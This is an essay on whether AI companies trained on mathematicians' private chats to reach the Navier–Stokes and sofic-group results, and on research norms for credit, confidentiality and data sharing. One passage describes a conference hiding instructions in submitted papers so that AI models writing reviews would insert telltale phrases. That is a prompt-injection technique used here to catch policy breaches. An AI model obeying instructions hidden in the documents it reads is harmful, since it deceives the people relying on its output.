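OpenAI's firmest denials concern its staff and agents. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told reporters that no people or AI systems had searched user data to solve the problem, according to The Next Web. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that nobody had looked at the pair's prompts and that the model ran on high-security computers without live web access. Outsiders have to take these statements on trust. Brown also said OpenAI's monitoring used to leave out evaluations, and The Next Web notes that no monitoring system caught an earlier incident involving a hijacked German wiki. OpenAI says it did monitor the Navier–Stokes agents.

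The company changed its wording on training within about a day. On Tuesday it said that de-identified data was unlikely to have influenced the system, but that it could not rule this out. On Wednesday evening it told the New York Times that it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months to have influenced the system in any way, including through training. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* includes the quotation.

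Both statements can be true, because the first covered everything the pair had ever typed into OpenAI's products and the second covered only the last two months. If a chat takes longer than two months to get from Codex into a training run, for example, OpenAI could be certain about recent prompts without checking them. OpenAI didn't say why it was certain.

The Euler breakthrough, the Lean check and the rewriting all came after 9 July, two months before 9 September. If OpenAI's statement is right, it deals with the most serious suspicion, that the model learned the pair's Euler proof from Codex and then extended it to Navier–Stokes.

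It doesn't cover the first ten months or so. Buckmaster says that for most of the year the pair worked through the literature, improved earlier results, and eventually found a smooth-force blowup for the porous media equation, which describes fluid seeping through materials like sand. The records from that period would not contain the Euler proof, but they could show which strategy two specialists thought was worth a year of work, along with some techniques for carrying it out. That information is probably less valuable than a finished proof, but a mathematician might well mind losing it.

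OpenAI's statement also named only Buckmaster and referred to prompts, while most of the pair's mathematics was in drafts. By October its wording was broader. According to Research POP's summary of Tom Howarth's article in *Science*, OpenAI said an investigation had confirmed that both men's "recent Codex activity" could not have influenced the model or the result. That should include drafts, but it still covers only recent work.

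Whether the earlier months matter depends on whether the pair used personal or business accounts, since OpenAI's training defaults differ between the two. Buckmaster's research funds could have paid for either kind. The Next Web pointed out that the dispute would be much clearer if people knew which plans the two men had used and whether their data was eligible for training. Buckmaster and Alpöge could say which plans they used.

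After reading that OpenAI had been training the model since 28 August, Buckmaster also wrote that the company was openly admitting to using training data from after the pair's discovery. That doesn't follow from the start date, which shows only that the model was new. A company can start training in late August on data it collected in the spring.

### Does the proof resemble the pair's work?

Altman wrote that once OpenAI could see the pair's papers, the two approaches appeared to be different. Scientific American reported that Bubeck told a press briefing on 8 September that OpenAI's model had solved the Euler problem by totally different means. The Navier–Stokes solution, however, followed a method similar to the pair's.

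Buckmaster found the similarity alarming. He and Alpöge had quietly chosen to attack the problem with a smooth force, and he knew of almost nobody else doing so. He thought a model would not arrive at that approach in a few days from the problem statement alone.

This argument is weaker than it seems. Almost nobody was working on the approach, but Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published their work on it. OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet, and OpenAI's paper places its proof in the same line of research. The official problem statement also mentions the smooth force, and OpenAI gave versions C and D to some of its agents from the start. A company with 10,000 agents can also try unpopular approaches that human specialists avoid because they would have to risk years on a single one.

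Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, read the pair's Euler papers before they came out. eChai Ventures' *The Navier-Stokes Week* (2026) reports that he saw nothing in principle to stop the method from reaching Navier–Stokes. Going from Euler to Navier–Stokes was therefore a natural step, and the question is how OpenAI's agents got as far as Euler. OpenAI says they solved Euler on their own, in the harder version without an outside force.

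OpenAI also cited the differences between the proofs in its defence, but it compared its proof with the pair's published papers, and they had put much more than those papers into Codex. When Alpöge started reading OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, he wrote that it looked more like another Euler proof that he and Buckmaster had found but not published. He said this in passing, among jokes, and accused nobody of copying. The pair's real progress began only in mid-August, so that proof was probably recent too, in which case OpenAI's two-month statement covers it.

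Proofs can also differ in every line and still come from the same idea. A model that had learned from the pair's chats that a smooth force was promising could have found its own way to use one. Similarities and differences between the proofs are therefore both weak evidence, because we would expect some of each whether or not OpenAI trained on the chats.

A comparison with the published literature would be more useful. On 20 November, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers, which he had found with Claude. Dehaye (2026), in *Who owns the embedding of your mathematics?*, describes a study of 58 steps in that proof. The researchers found an earlier documented technique behind every step, and for 48 of them an earlier argument was enough for the whole step. One of Alpöge's ingredients came from a manuscript that OpenAI had published. So a historic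 proof can consist almost entirely of published techniques. If a similar study of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof found a step that was in the pair's drafts and nowhere in the literature, that would be real evidence that the proof drew on the drafts. If every step could be traced to published papers, the drafts would not be needed to explain the proof.

### What a rumour can do

OpenAI and Buckmaster agree that OpenAI started work because of a rumour, and the rumour was mostly wrong. Andrew Curran, who writes about AI, predicted on X that Anthropic would soon announce that Claude had solved Navier–Stokes. The post reached 3.4 million views over a weekend. Curran later said that he had no independent information. Elliot Glazer of Epoch AI, who had heard the story through OpenAI employees, tried to find its source. None of the people spreading it at OpenAI could trace it to anyone outside the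 company. Glazer later learned that the original version was that Claude had proved both Navier–Stokes and the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium Prize problem, to be true. The pair had solved neither, and the answer to Navier–Stokes turned out to be the opposite.

Even a wrong rumour is useful to a company deciding where to spend its computing power. Nobody knows in advance whether an old problem will take a week or another century, so spending millions on one is a bad bet. Willison estimates that the text the agents generated across all the problems would have cost $15 million at public prices for OpenAI's Astra model. A report that somebody has just solved a problem with AI improves the odds, because it suggests that current models are good enough. Willison compares this to computer security, where a rumour of a flaw in a program can now be enough for someone to set agents searching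 until they find it.

The rumour explains the timing better than the chats do. People at OpenAI decided to work on Navier–Stokes on 1 September, and they have said why. A model that had absorbed the pair's ideas would not have made that decision by itself.

A rumour could also have included part of the method. Buckmaster says that Alpöge received tips that somebody had passed information about their progress to OpenAI. Kevin Bryan, an economist at the University of Toronto, believed that OpenAI had chosen its approach partly because of rumours about a promising strategy, but he called it unfair to suggest that the company had trained on the pair's chats. OpenAI says only that it heard that problems had been solved. If somebody did describe the strategy by word of mouth, no privacy setting in Codex could have prevented it. The pair might then have a complaint about how OpenAI behaved towards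 rivals, but not about their consent to training.

People don't need a rumour to go after less famous problems. In *Mathematics in the Dark Forest* (2026), Anderson, a mathematician at Ohio State University, describes how anyone can now paste a published conjecture into a chatbot, add a few words of encouragement and wait an hour or two. He thinks a list of open problems has become "a bullseye painted on your field". Mathematicians who publish such a list can at least decide to take that risk, but Buckmaster and Alpöge had chosen to keep quiet.

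### Andreas Thom's two questions

On 1 August, OpenAI announced that Astra had solved ten open problems. One, unsolved for about 27 years, was whether every group is sofic. A group is a collection of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the rotations of a cube. It is sofic if, for any finite number of its operations, reshuffling a finite set of objects can imitate the rules for combining them as closely as we like. Astra constructed the first non-sofic group.

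Thom knew the method well. He and Gábor Kun of the Rényi Institute in Budapest had published an approach based on expanders, which are networks with few links that are still very hard to cut in two. They aimed to design a group that could be sofic only if certain expanders contained a pattern that expanders can't contain. Thom thought that approaches based on quantum games were more promising, but he and a colleague in Dresden had also spent the previous months discussing extensions of his own approach with ChatGPT.

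He therefore wrote to Bubeck and Mark Sellke, another OpenAI researcher, to ask whether those conversations were in the training data or whether the model could access them while it reasoned. Sellke replied, "Regarding your conversations with ChatGPT: that did not happen." The security blog The CyberSec Guru quotes the exchange at length in *Did OpenAI’s Group Theory Breakthrough Come From a Mathematician’s Private ChatGPT Conversations?*

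Thom returned to this answer in September, when OpenAI said it could not rule out an influence from de-identified data in Buckmaster's case. OpenAI was now drawing the distinction he had asked about, between looking up a chat and training on it. He concluded that Sellke could have justified denying only that a chat had been looked up, and he called the denial "plainly dishonest", a phrase Notebookcheck used as its headline in *Plainly dishonest* (2026). He said that only OpenAI had the data to settle the matter, so it should give the basis for any categorical denial.

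The evidence doesn't establish dishonesty. Sellke's answer was about Astra, while OpenAI's later, hedged answer was about an internal model that it was still training in September. The company may have been able to exclude Thom's chats from Astra's training data but not Buckmaster's from the newer model's. Sellke may also have read the question as one about copying and answered too quickly. Thom's complaint that the reply gave him no way to tell is better supported. He had asked a precise question with two parts, and the one-sentence reply doesn't show that anybody checked both.

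Thom's case is stronger than Buckmaster's in one respect, because he switched off training on his conversations on 29 June, about a month before OpenAI's announcement. Training must have been on before then, so OpenAI's terms allowed it to use his earlier chats, and the opt-out did not cover them. His colleague's account would have had its own setting.

Published work is again the obvious rival explanation. OpenAI acknowledged that its result relied heavily on earlier papers by Thom and Kun, according to InternetUA's *Математик Андреас Том просить OpenAI довести, що вона не використала його роботу* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of The Verge's report. A model could have learned the techniques in detail from those papers. Thom was surprised that it had chosen a less favoured route, but a model, like the Navier–Stokes agents, can try an unfashionable idea with little effort. The CyberSec Guru,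 which is very critical of OpenAI, also accepts that any competent team could have built on the published papers. If one of Thom's private extensions appeared in Astra's proof, it would be better evidence than his published techniques, but he hasn't said that one did.

Whatever happened to his own chats, he thinks it is unacceptable for a company to improve its models with users' unpublished research and then use those models to compete with them for priority, without consent, disclosure or proper credit. Before OpenAI answered him, he warned the company that the lack of transparency would harm mathematics as a shared activity more than the new results would help it.

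### A similar question for Anthropic

After announcing that it had identified a new enzyme system, Anthropic faced the same question as OpenAI. The computational biologist Mario Rodríguez Mestre said that his group had been working on systems of this kind for years and that Claude had seen the group's unpublished drafts. According to Research POP, Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts.

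This reply is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's terms, which allow training on some personal chats. Anthropic may have meant only a particular model, or chats from the kind of account that Rodríguez Mestre used. If so, it gave a short, general answer to a specific question, much as Sellke did.

Howarth's article in *Science* also describes a risk to all these researchers. Companies often protect privacy by studying users only in large groups, which works well when thousands of people ask about the same thing. But a few specialists who keep returning to one unusual problem would stand out even without their names. Nothing in these cases suggests that a company found an idea this way, though questions about a blowup with a smooth force or a matching problem on expanders would be easy to spot.

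### After September

The dispute quickly damaged OpenAI's relations with mathematicians. Сизов (2026) reports in *Ворожнеча OpenAI з математиками загострюється* that on 10 September the company withdrew its sponsorship of a mathematics event at the California Institute of Technology after researchers there criticised it. In the same week, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, signed an open letter about AI companies' race to solve famous problems. Сизов reports that other mathematicians had begun to wonder about their own use of Codex. He expects more secrecy if a company that notices a promising line of research can spend tens of millions of dollars to reach the result first.

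The researchers in Howarth's article have not simply stopped using AI, but they want to know much more about what happens to the material they share. On 3 December Dehaye, a former number theorist who now helps people get their data back from online platforms, urged mathematicians to send formal data requests to the companies whose AI they use. Thom could use such a request to find out what OpenAI still holds under his name. He probably wouldn't get chats that OpenAI has already de-identified, which are the ones OpenAI could not rule out in Buckmaster's case.

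## What do research norms say about using other people's work?

When Thom objected to companies using mathematicians' unpublished research to compete with them for priority, he relied on expectations researchers had of one another long before chatbots existed. Journals, universities and funders have made some of these into written rules, and others are just good manners. Whether they also bind AI companies is a separate question. The expectations among researchers are fairly clear about published work and much less clear about everything else.

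### Results in exchange for credit

The American sociologist Robert Merton (1942), in *The Normative Structure of Science*, described four norms that scientists hold one another to. One, which he called "communism", is that discoveries belong to everyone. Boyle's law is named after Robert Boyle, but neither he nor his heirs had any say over who used it. According to Merton, recognition is the only property a scientist keeps in a discovery. He thought this explained why scientists fight bitterly over who made a discovery first, even though they readily give their results away.

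Merton also thought that scientists disapprove of secrecy, even when the secretive person gains nothing from it. His example is Henry Cavendish, the eighteenth-century chemist and physicist, who left many of his discoveries unpublished. Merton quotes the novelist Aldous Huxley, who admired Cavendish's genius but thought him selfish.

In *The Scientific Community* (1965), the sociologist Warren Hagstrom compared publishing a paper to giving a present. Journals call papers "contributions" and don't pay for them. A scientist isn't supposed to ask for anything in return, but she will resent colleagues who use her result without acknowledging it, as people resent a friend who often comes to dinner and never invites them back. Hagstrom noticed that scientists think less of textbooks, which earn royalties, than of original papers. In an interview excerpted in New Savanna's *Mathematicians are concerned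 that exploitation by the AI industry threatens the long-term* (2026), the mathematician Michael Harris of Columbia University called mathematics one of the few successful examples of a gift economy.

A published paper is not quite a free contribution, because its author expects credit in return. Other researchers give that credit after they use the work, without negotiating it.

Critics have objected that real scientists are more secretive and competitive than these norms suggest. Ian Mitroff interviewed scientists who studied the Apollo moon rocks, and reported in 1974 that many of them thought secrecy was useful, for example as protection against theft. In 2002 Eric Campbell and colleagues published a survey of American geneticists. Of those who had asked other academics for data or materials behind a published paper, 47% said that somebody had refused them in the previous three years.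 Only 12% of geneticists admitted refusing a request themselves. The gap may exist because a few people receive most of the requests, or because people remember being refused better than they remember refusing. The most common reason for refusing was the effort involved, but many wanted to protect a student's or junior colleague's chance to publish.

These findings are consistent with Merton's account, since he was describing what scientists think they owe one another, and people often break rules they believe in. But they show a weakness in the bargain, because if credit goes to whoever publishes first, a scientist has good reason to share everything once the paper is out and very little before then.

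### Asking first

Anyone, including a rival or a hostile critic, may use published work without asking but must cite it. Under the American Mathematical Society's ethical guidelines, mathematicians can't claim to have found a widely known result independently just because they didn't know about it.

The rule for unpublished work is to ask. A mathematician who hears a lemma from a colleague can think about it, but needs her agreement before putting it in a paper. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, tells authors to get written permission before citing a private communication.

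Whether a talk counts as public depends on the setting. Most people treat what is said in a public lecture as public. The organisers of the Gordon Research Conferences, a long-running series of small scientific meetings, treat everything a speaker presents as private unless the speaker agrees otherwise, so that people will talk about unfinished work.

The discovery of DNA's structure is probably the best-known case of researchers using someone's data without asking. In early 1953 Maurice Wilkins showed James Watson an X-ray photograph from Rosalind Franklin's work at King's College London without telling her. Francis Crick also read a report to a funding body that contained her measurements. Max Perutz, who passed the report on, later pointed out that it wasn't confidential. When Watson and Crick published the double helix that April, they acknowledged only a general knowledge of unpublished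 results by Wilkins, Franklin and their colleagues, although her measurements had helped them considerably. Historians still argue about how badly they behaved, but asking her would have settled most of the argument. *From Rosalind Franklin to Barack Obama*, an article on data sharing in genomics, treats the episode as an early example of problems geneticists still have.

### Plagiarism without copying

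US government rules define plagiarism as more than copying sentences. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024) defines it as the "appropriation of another person's ideas, processes, results, or words, without giving appropriate credit". The current version has applied since January 2026 to research funded by the US Public Health Service, which includes the National Institutes of Health (NIH). An older policy for all federally funded research uses the same definition.

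This definition does not depend on permission. A chemist who uses a published method without asking has not plagiarised if she cites it, but a student who copies a page and hands it in as her own work commits plagiarism even if the page's author agreed.

Under the rule, officials can find someone guilty of research misconduct only if the conduct departs significantly from what the research community accepts and the person acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly (with indifference to a known risk). The evidence must also make guilt more likely than not. An honest mistake doesn't count, so a physicist who forgets that he first heard an idea from a colleague at a conference has probably not committed misconduct, though he still owes the colleague a correction.

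HHS also excludes disputes over authorship and credit from its definition of plagiarism, including those between former collaborators. If two biologists run a project together and one later publishes without the other, their university may have to resolve the dispute, but the government won't treat it as plagiarism. This is sensible, because both may have a fair claim to the ideas. But it means the rule doesn't cover many of the most painful disputes in science.

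It is harder to prove that someone stole an idea than that they copied text. Software can quickly find matching passages, but two people can easily have the same idea independently, especially if they have read the same papers. Laboratory notebooks, drafts and emails often settle such cases because they show who had which ideas, and when. Investigators may therefore treat it as evidence of misconduct if the accused claims to have these records but refuses to produce them, or deliberately destroys them after learning of the allegations.

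### Confidentiality in peer review

Before publishing a paper, a journal editor sends the manuscript to a few specialists for criticism. The author doesn't choose them, and they are often the author's closest competitors because few other people can judge the work. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journal editors, tells reviewers to keep manuscripts confidential and not to use what they learn for their own advantage.

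Some reviewers steal from the manuscripts they review. In 2016 Michael Dansinger of Tufts Medical Center published an open letter in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* to a reviewer who had read his team's manuscript for that journal and, after the journal rejected it, published it elsewhere as his own. The theft came to light because the reviewer copied the text. A reviewer who took only the idea and ran the experiment himself would be much harder to catch.

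AI assistants created a different problem, because a reviewer who pastes a manuscript into one may pass it to a company without meaning any harm. The main funders and editors responded quickly:

- In June 2023 the NIH banned reviewers of grant applications from using generative AI to analyse applications or write critiques, on the grounds that this breaches confidentiality.
- In December 2023 the US National Science Foundation barred reviewers from uploading proposals to AI tools it had not approved.
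- The ICMJE tells reviewers not to upload manuscripts to AI tools that can't guarantee confidentiality, and to ask the journal before using AI in a review.
- Large publishers, including Springer Nature and Elsevier, also ask reviewers not to upload manuscripts.

The International Conference on Machine Learning was more flexible in 2026 and used two policies. The stricter one barred reviewers from using AI models. The other let them use AI models to understand a paper and polish a review, provided that the service did not train on the text and limited how long it kept the text. The organisers also hid instructions in the submitted files that would lead an AI model to include telltale phrases in its review. They rejected nearly 500 papers linked to reviewers who had accepted the strict policy and then broken it.

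The strict rules protect authors well only if reviewers obey them, and many scientists already use ChatGPT to assess manuscripts. The conference's second policy is probably closer to what authors care about, since many would object to a company keeping their unpublished theorem but few to a reviewer using a grammar checker.

### Data shared before publication

Geneticists had to work out what to do when a project releases its data long before anyone has written a paper about it. In 1996, leaders of the Human Genome Project met in Bermuda and agreed to put DNA sequences online quickly, usually within a day of producing them. Outside researchers used the sequence to publish 30 disease genes before the project had published its own draft. But the people who had done the sequencing wanted to write the first overall analysis, and anyone could use the online data to write one before them.

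Scientists have since tried several answers to this problem.

| | Fort Lauderdale, 2003 | Toronto, 2009 | GISAID, launched 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who shares | Large projects funded to build a resource for everyone | Producers of large biological reference datasets | Laboratories and health authorities that sequence viruses |
| What users should do | Cite the data; respect the producers' interest in publishing | The same, and talk to the producers if their plans overlap | Identify themselves, credit the laboratories, try to collaborate, and not pass data on |
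| What happens on breach | No penalty | Reviewers or editors may object | Loss of access, possibly without notice |
| Main weakness | Unclear whether producers may publish first | Depends on goodwill | GISAID both writes and enforces the rules |

The Wellcome Trust's *Sharing Data from Large-scale Biological Research Projects* (2003) describes the meeting in Florida where about 40 scientists, editors and database staff reached the first agreement. Wellcome is a British charity that funds medical research. The participants divided responsibility among funders, data producers and users. Funders would require free release and pay the producers to analyse their own data. Producers would release everything immediately and publish a description of the project that users could cite. Users could do whatever they liked with the data, but should respect the producers' legitimate interests.

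The participants considered guaranteeing producers the first publication but decided they couldn't, because the necessary restrictions would defeat the purpose of early release. They asked producers to accept occasional breaches of etiquette as a "necessary risk". This was reasonable to ask of a big sequencing centre, which received public money specifically to produce data for others and often had little direct competition.

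The genome data sharing agreement was also vague. According to Berkeley Lab's *Updating the Genome Data Sharing Agreement* (2019), scientists argued for years about whether it implicitly gave data producers the right to publish first. Cautious users might wait for a paper that never came while others went ahead. In 2019 fifty co-authors published *Toward unrestricted use of public genomic data* in *Science* to try to end the uncertainty.

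The Toronto meeting had already defined the producers' first chance more precisely. Its participants recommended that producers publish a "marker paper" early on, stating which analyses they planned. If producers wanted a protected period, it should cover only analyses of the whole dataset and ideally last no more than a year. A team that sequenced a thousand tumours, for example, could ask others to wait for its overall survey, but a biologist interested in a single gene could publish immediately. Someone whose plans overlapped with the team's should contact them, and they might agree to publish together.

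There was no penalty for ignoring the recommendations. The participants mostly relied on journal reviewers to check that authors had followed the conditions attached to the data. They also reported that outsiders' papers had rarely spoiled the producers' own publications. That is reassuring, but it is based on the experience of people at a meeting, not a count.

### GISAID and the power to cut people off

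GISAID is a nonprofit database of virus sequences, best known for Covid-19. It grew out of a dispute about fairness in which Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to the World Health Organization in 2007, because companies elsewhere could turn them into vaccines that Indonesians couldn't afford. GISAID's founders hoped that countries would share more if they kept their rights in the data and users had to sign an agreement. This seems to have worked, since by GISAID's own count the average country shares 90% of its Covid virus sequences only there (GISAID, 2026).

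GISAID's (2011) agreement for influenza data requires users to name the laboratories that collected and sequenced each virus, and to make their best efforts to collaborate with those that collected the samples. Users may not give the data to anyone who has not signed the agreement. Any breach ends a user's rights automatically, without written notice. GISAID can also suspend access without warning, or end the agreement without cause with 30 days' notice. Disputes with users go to arbitration in Germany.

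A dispute over the duty to collaborate arose in March 2023. Chinese scientists had uploaded to GISAID sequences from swabs taken at the Wuhan market linked to many early Covid cases. Florence Débarre, a French evolutionary biologist, noticed the sequences and, with colleagues outside China, posted a report on the animals whose genetic material was in the swabs. GISAID suspended the group's access, saying they had broken its terms and knew that the Chinese team's own paper was under review. The group said they had offered to collaborate. GISAID restored their access a day later as a show of goodwill, according to Science Chronicle's *GISAID temporarily lifts ban on authors of Zenodo report on the origin* (2025).

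Both sides could claim to have followed the rules, because nobody had defined "best efforts". It was unclear whether a user had to wait if a laboratory didn't reply or said no. A month's delay might be fine for a paper on virus evolution, but not for evidence about the origin of a pandemic.

Critics say that GISAID also uses its power unpredictably. South China Morning Post's *Global virus database pledges clarity* recounts a report in *Science* about a team at Scripps Research in California that lost its data stream for around a week after publishing a paper. On the day of publication, a researcher close to the team received a message from a GISAID representative that included "I warned you". GISAID told the researcher that the interruption was a technical problem, and told the newspaper that it had never retaliated against anyone.

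A larger dispute began on 1 October 2025, when GISAID stopped updating the file behind Nextstrain, a website that draws family trees of viruses so that scientists can spot new variants. *Interruption to GISAID-based SARS-CoV-2 sequence analyses* (Bedford and Neher, 2025) reports that GISAID cited limited resources and low demand for some data packages. Nextstrain's developers replied that the packages were a by-product and that the file was meant to keep the trees up to date. GISAID offered to run the analysis itself, but the developers wanted to keep Nextstrain's work clearly separate from other people's.

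GISAID defended its decisions in *Facts surrounding data-related complaints, 20 January 2026* (2026). It said that one scientist had given their credentials to other people, and that one dashboard had let users download details of more than 17 million viruses, although its developer had promised to show only summaries. If so, these were serious breaches, because the laboratories had shared their data on the understanding that every user would agree to GISAID's terms. GISAID added that these people had lost only their special data feeds and could still use the database like anyone else. In Nextstrain's case, it again cited low demand and said that the developer had never followed up its offer. Nextstrain's developers rejected this account in *Joint response to GISAID regarding termination of SARS-CoV-2 data feeds* (Bedford and Neher, 2026) and said that they no longer expected the feed to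 return.

Outsiders can't easily judge who is right in each case. Contributors need somebody to enforce the terms, or the promises to them would mean little. The Fort Lauderdale participants couldn't punish anyone. GISAID can, but it also holds the data, investigates breaches and decides the penalty, and it may punish people who have done nothing wrong. It has a compliance board that hears appeals, though Think Global Health's *To Finish the Pandemic Agreement, WHO Needs a Trustworthy Viral Database* reports long-standing complaints about opaque governance.

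### The quarrel over "research parasites"

Not all doctors who run clinical trials agreed with the Fort Lauderdale participants' assumption that anyone may use published data for any purpose. In January 2016, the medical journal editors proposed in ICMJE's *Sharing Clinical Trial Data* that authors share the patient data behind a published trial within six months, with names removed. They argued that the patients had put themselves at risk and deserved to have their data used well.

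A day later Dan Longo and Jeffrey Drazen, two editors of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, published a sceptical editorial, which Language Log's *#IAmAResearchParasite* (2016) quotes at length. They worried that outsiders would misunderstand how a trial had worked. They also described a fear that people who had not helped run a trial would use its data for their own ends, perhaps publishing analyses that the trial's team had planned, or even trying to disprove its findings. They wrote that some researchers called such people "research parasites".

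Scientists soon began calling themselves research parasites on Twitter. Within days, Drazen wrote that the journal was committed to data sharing and that the insult had come from trial doctors the editors had spoken to. He added that people who analyse other researchers' data can do a lot for human health.

The complaint about disproof was the weakest part of the editorial. *A reply to "Data Sharing"*, a letter from the FGED Society, which promoted standards for genomic data, described disproving earlier claims as exactly how science should work. Its signatories thought that users must fully acknowledge the source of the data but need not collaborate with the people who collected it, who may have conflicting goals or not get on with them. If outsiders might misunderstand the data, the signatories' remedy was to describe it better. The *New England Journal* declined to print the letter.

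The worry about lost papers deserves more sympathy. A large trial can take many years, and the first publication usually answers only its main question. The team has often planned further papers, which junior members may be counting on for their careers. A statistician who downloads the data after six months could publish one of those papers in a few weeks. *Data Sharing*, an article for a network of medical journal editors, notes that many people wanted two years before sharing, or even five for complex trials.

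Longo and Drazen proposed that new users work with the original team and share authorship. *A research symbiont* (2016) agreed that people who share data deserve more recognition but questioned whether co-authorship was the right kind. Authors have to stand behind a paper, so a critic can hardly co-author one that rejects the other person's conclusions. An earlier code, proposed in *Whose data set is it anyway?* (2006), handled this quite well. Under it, new users should contact the trial team first and offer co-authorship, but the team would have no veto and could publish a commentary alongside the new analysis if it disagreed.

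The editors eventually required less than they had proposed. According to Taichman, Sahni and colleagues in 2017, trial authors must register a plan for sharing data and include a statement about it in their papers. An author can comply by stating that the data will not be available. *Hiding in plain sight* describes the Research Parasite Awards, which scientists set up in response to the editorial to reward so-called parasites and present every January in Hawaii.

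### What publication changes

In all these cases, the purpose of access determines how unpublished work may be used. A reviewer sees a manuscript in order to judge it, and may not use it to improve his own experiment, even if he would cite the author. Once work is published, hardly anyone asks about purpose. A rival can use a theorem to reach the next result first, a critic can use a dataset to refute its owner, and a company can build a product on either. GISAID's influenza agreement expressly allows users to develop vaccines and treatments.

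The duty to give credit applies before and after publication and doesn't expire. Data producers also get the first chance to publish, but only for a limited time, and people disagree about how long. One year may be more than enough for a DNA sequence that a machine read overnight but too short for a trial that took ten years, so it makes sense for the period to depend on how much work the data took.

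The rules work less well when two people have the same idea. In June 1858 Charles Darwin received an essay from Alfred Russel Wallace, then travelling in the Malay Archipelago, that set out the theory of natural selection. Darwin had worked on the theory for twenty years without publishing it. Wallace had asked Darwin to show the essay to the geologist Charles Lyell if he thought it good enough. Lyell and the botanist Joseph Hooker arranged for a London scientific society to hear both men's work on the same evening, with extracts from Darwin's older writings first.

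Wallace got credit, and Darwin's drafts and letters showed that he hadn't taken the idea from Wallace. But Wallace had sent the essay for an opinion, and nobody asked whether he agreed to the arrangement, because a letter to him would have taken months. He said afterwards that he was pleased with it.

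## Is training on published research without asking wrong?

Researchers may use one another's published work without permission as long as they credit the source. AI companies have trained models on published papers without permission, and the models' output often omits the source of an idea. The companies' defenders think training is an ordinary use of published work, like reading it. Some critics call it theft. Whether training is wrong depends in large part on how closely it resembles the uses that researchers already accept.

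### Does a model learn as a student does?

The most common defence is that researchers publish so that anyone can learn from their work, and training is a way of learning. On this view, a company that trains on a paper needs no more permission than a student who reads it in a library.

Researchers publish for everyone. A chemist doesn't expect students to ask her before reading her paper, and she can't object if one of them gets rich from what he learned. It is less clear that training a model counts as learning in the same sense, but in some ways it does. After a good course, a student can rarely recite the textbook but can solve problems that aren't in it, and the same may well be true of a model trained on the textbook.

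| | A student | A model |
|---|---|---|
| Asks authors first | No | Its developer usually doesn't |
| Keeps the exact text | Rarely | Rarely, more often if the text is repeated |
| Amount read | Perhaps a few thousand papers in a career | As much as the company can collect |
| Copies that can work at once | One | About 10,000 agents on Navier–Stokes |
| Can name the source of an idea | Usually | Often not, unless it searches for the source |
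| Who controls the resulting skill | The student | The company |

The difference in scale affects what authors can reasonably have permitted. If a farmer lets people walk across a field and pick blackberries, a jam company would be wrong to take that as permission to send forty pickers with crates, even though the farmer never ruled out companies. People who give informal permission have a normal amount of use in mind, and a mathematician who published in 1995 was thinking of human readers, perhaps a few dozen of them.

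Unlike picking blackberries, training models on a paper leaves it available to everyone else. But researchers could become less willing to publish, because they share ideas partly in the hope of credit and a fair chance to develop them. In a remark that Willison quotes, Terence Tao warned that mathematicians may now have an incentive to stop sharing promising directions, which would "reverse centuries of traditions of open science". He may be too gloomy, since someone who fears that a company will develop an idea first could also publish sooner to establish priority. The danger also comes mainly from companies racing for results, which they could do with any strong model, even one whose training data they had paid for.

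Students also often give something back by working in the field, where they review papers, teach and cite the people they learned from. But nobody thinks a student who stops doing research and joins a hedge fund has wronged the people whose papers she read, so private profit alone can't make training wrong. The comparison with students fails more clearly on citation. A student who uses a colleague's lemma can usually remember whose it was, and people expect her to look it up if she can't.

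### The Leiden Declaration

In September 2025, about 60 mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers, historians and social scientists met at Leiden University to discuss the mechanisation of mathematics. A smaller group, including Michael Harris, spent the next eight months writing the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026). They published it on 2 June with the endorsement of the International Mathematical Union, and more than 2,600 people have signed it. The declaration covers many other subjects, such as peer review and disclosure of AI use, but the group had two main complaints about training.

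The group wrote that models trained on published work often produce answers without properly citing the people whose work they combine. It also wrote, without giving examples, that companies built many models by exploiting licences and access arrangements not designed with AI in mind, or by violating copyright.

The group asked mathematical societies to draft sample licences that protect authors. It wanted companies to get consent before using material as training data, and it wanted publishing agreements to let authors opt out. These demands don't quite match. If an author signs the standard form without thinking about it, a consent rule keeps their work out of the training data, while an opt-out rule allows it in. Perhaps the group meant the opt-out as a minimum that publishers could adopt quickly.

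### Do open licences settle it?

Some authors have given written permission for reuse. The Creative Commons Attribution licence, which many open-access journals use, lets anyone copy and adapt a paper, even for profit, if they credit the author. Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, also has a licence that allows commercial use. If training is a kind of reuse, companies already have permission to train on this material.

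The Leiden group objects that nobody designed these licences with AI in mind. That is true, but the objection is weak because an open licence exists partly to cover uses the author hasn't thought of. Someone who chose one in 2012 gave up the right to choose who uses the work, and a licence that excluded every unforeseen use would be nearly useless.

The argument from licences doesn't cover every case, though. Many papers carry no open licence, and a mathematician who puts a free PDF on her homepage has invited people to read it and little more. Some authors chose an open licence only because their funder insisted. The Attribution licence also requires credit. If a model restates a lemma from such a paper without naming the author, the company has used the permission but ignored the condition attached to it. Whether this breaks the licence is a legal question, but the author could fairly feel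 cheated.

Mathlib's volunteers can't make that complaint so easily, but some may have a different one. They spent years writing formal proofs for other mathematicians to build on. According to the Leiden group, AI developers use these proofs as an almost unlimited source of checkable practice tasks for general-purpose models. The group fears that some of those models will be used for warfare and mass surveillance. Volunteers may hate that use of their work, but the licence allows it.

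### Does it matter that nobody asked?

Artists have made similar complaints about training without consent. In *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), an interview study of queer artists, participants called such training "stealing" and "theft". One compared it to tracing another person's drawing without consent or credit, which fan artists condemn. Fan artists may freely use a "base", a drawing shared for others to build on, and the same participant thought a model trained on a consensual dataset would be more ethical.

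This comparison doesn't transfer well to research, where there is no rule against tracing. Anyone may use a colleague's published theorem in full and build on it if they credit her. A general rule against using people's work in ways they haven't agreed to would also forbid things that researchers value, such as refuting their papers.

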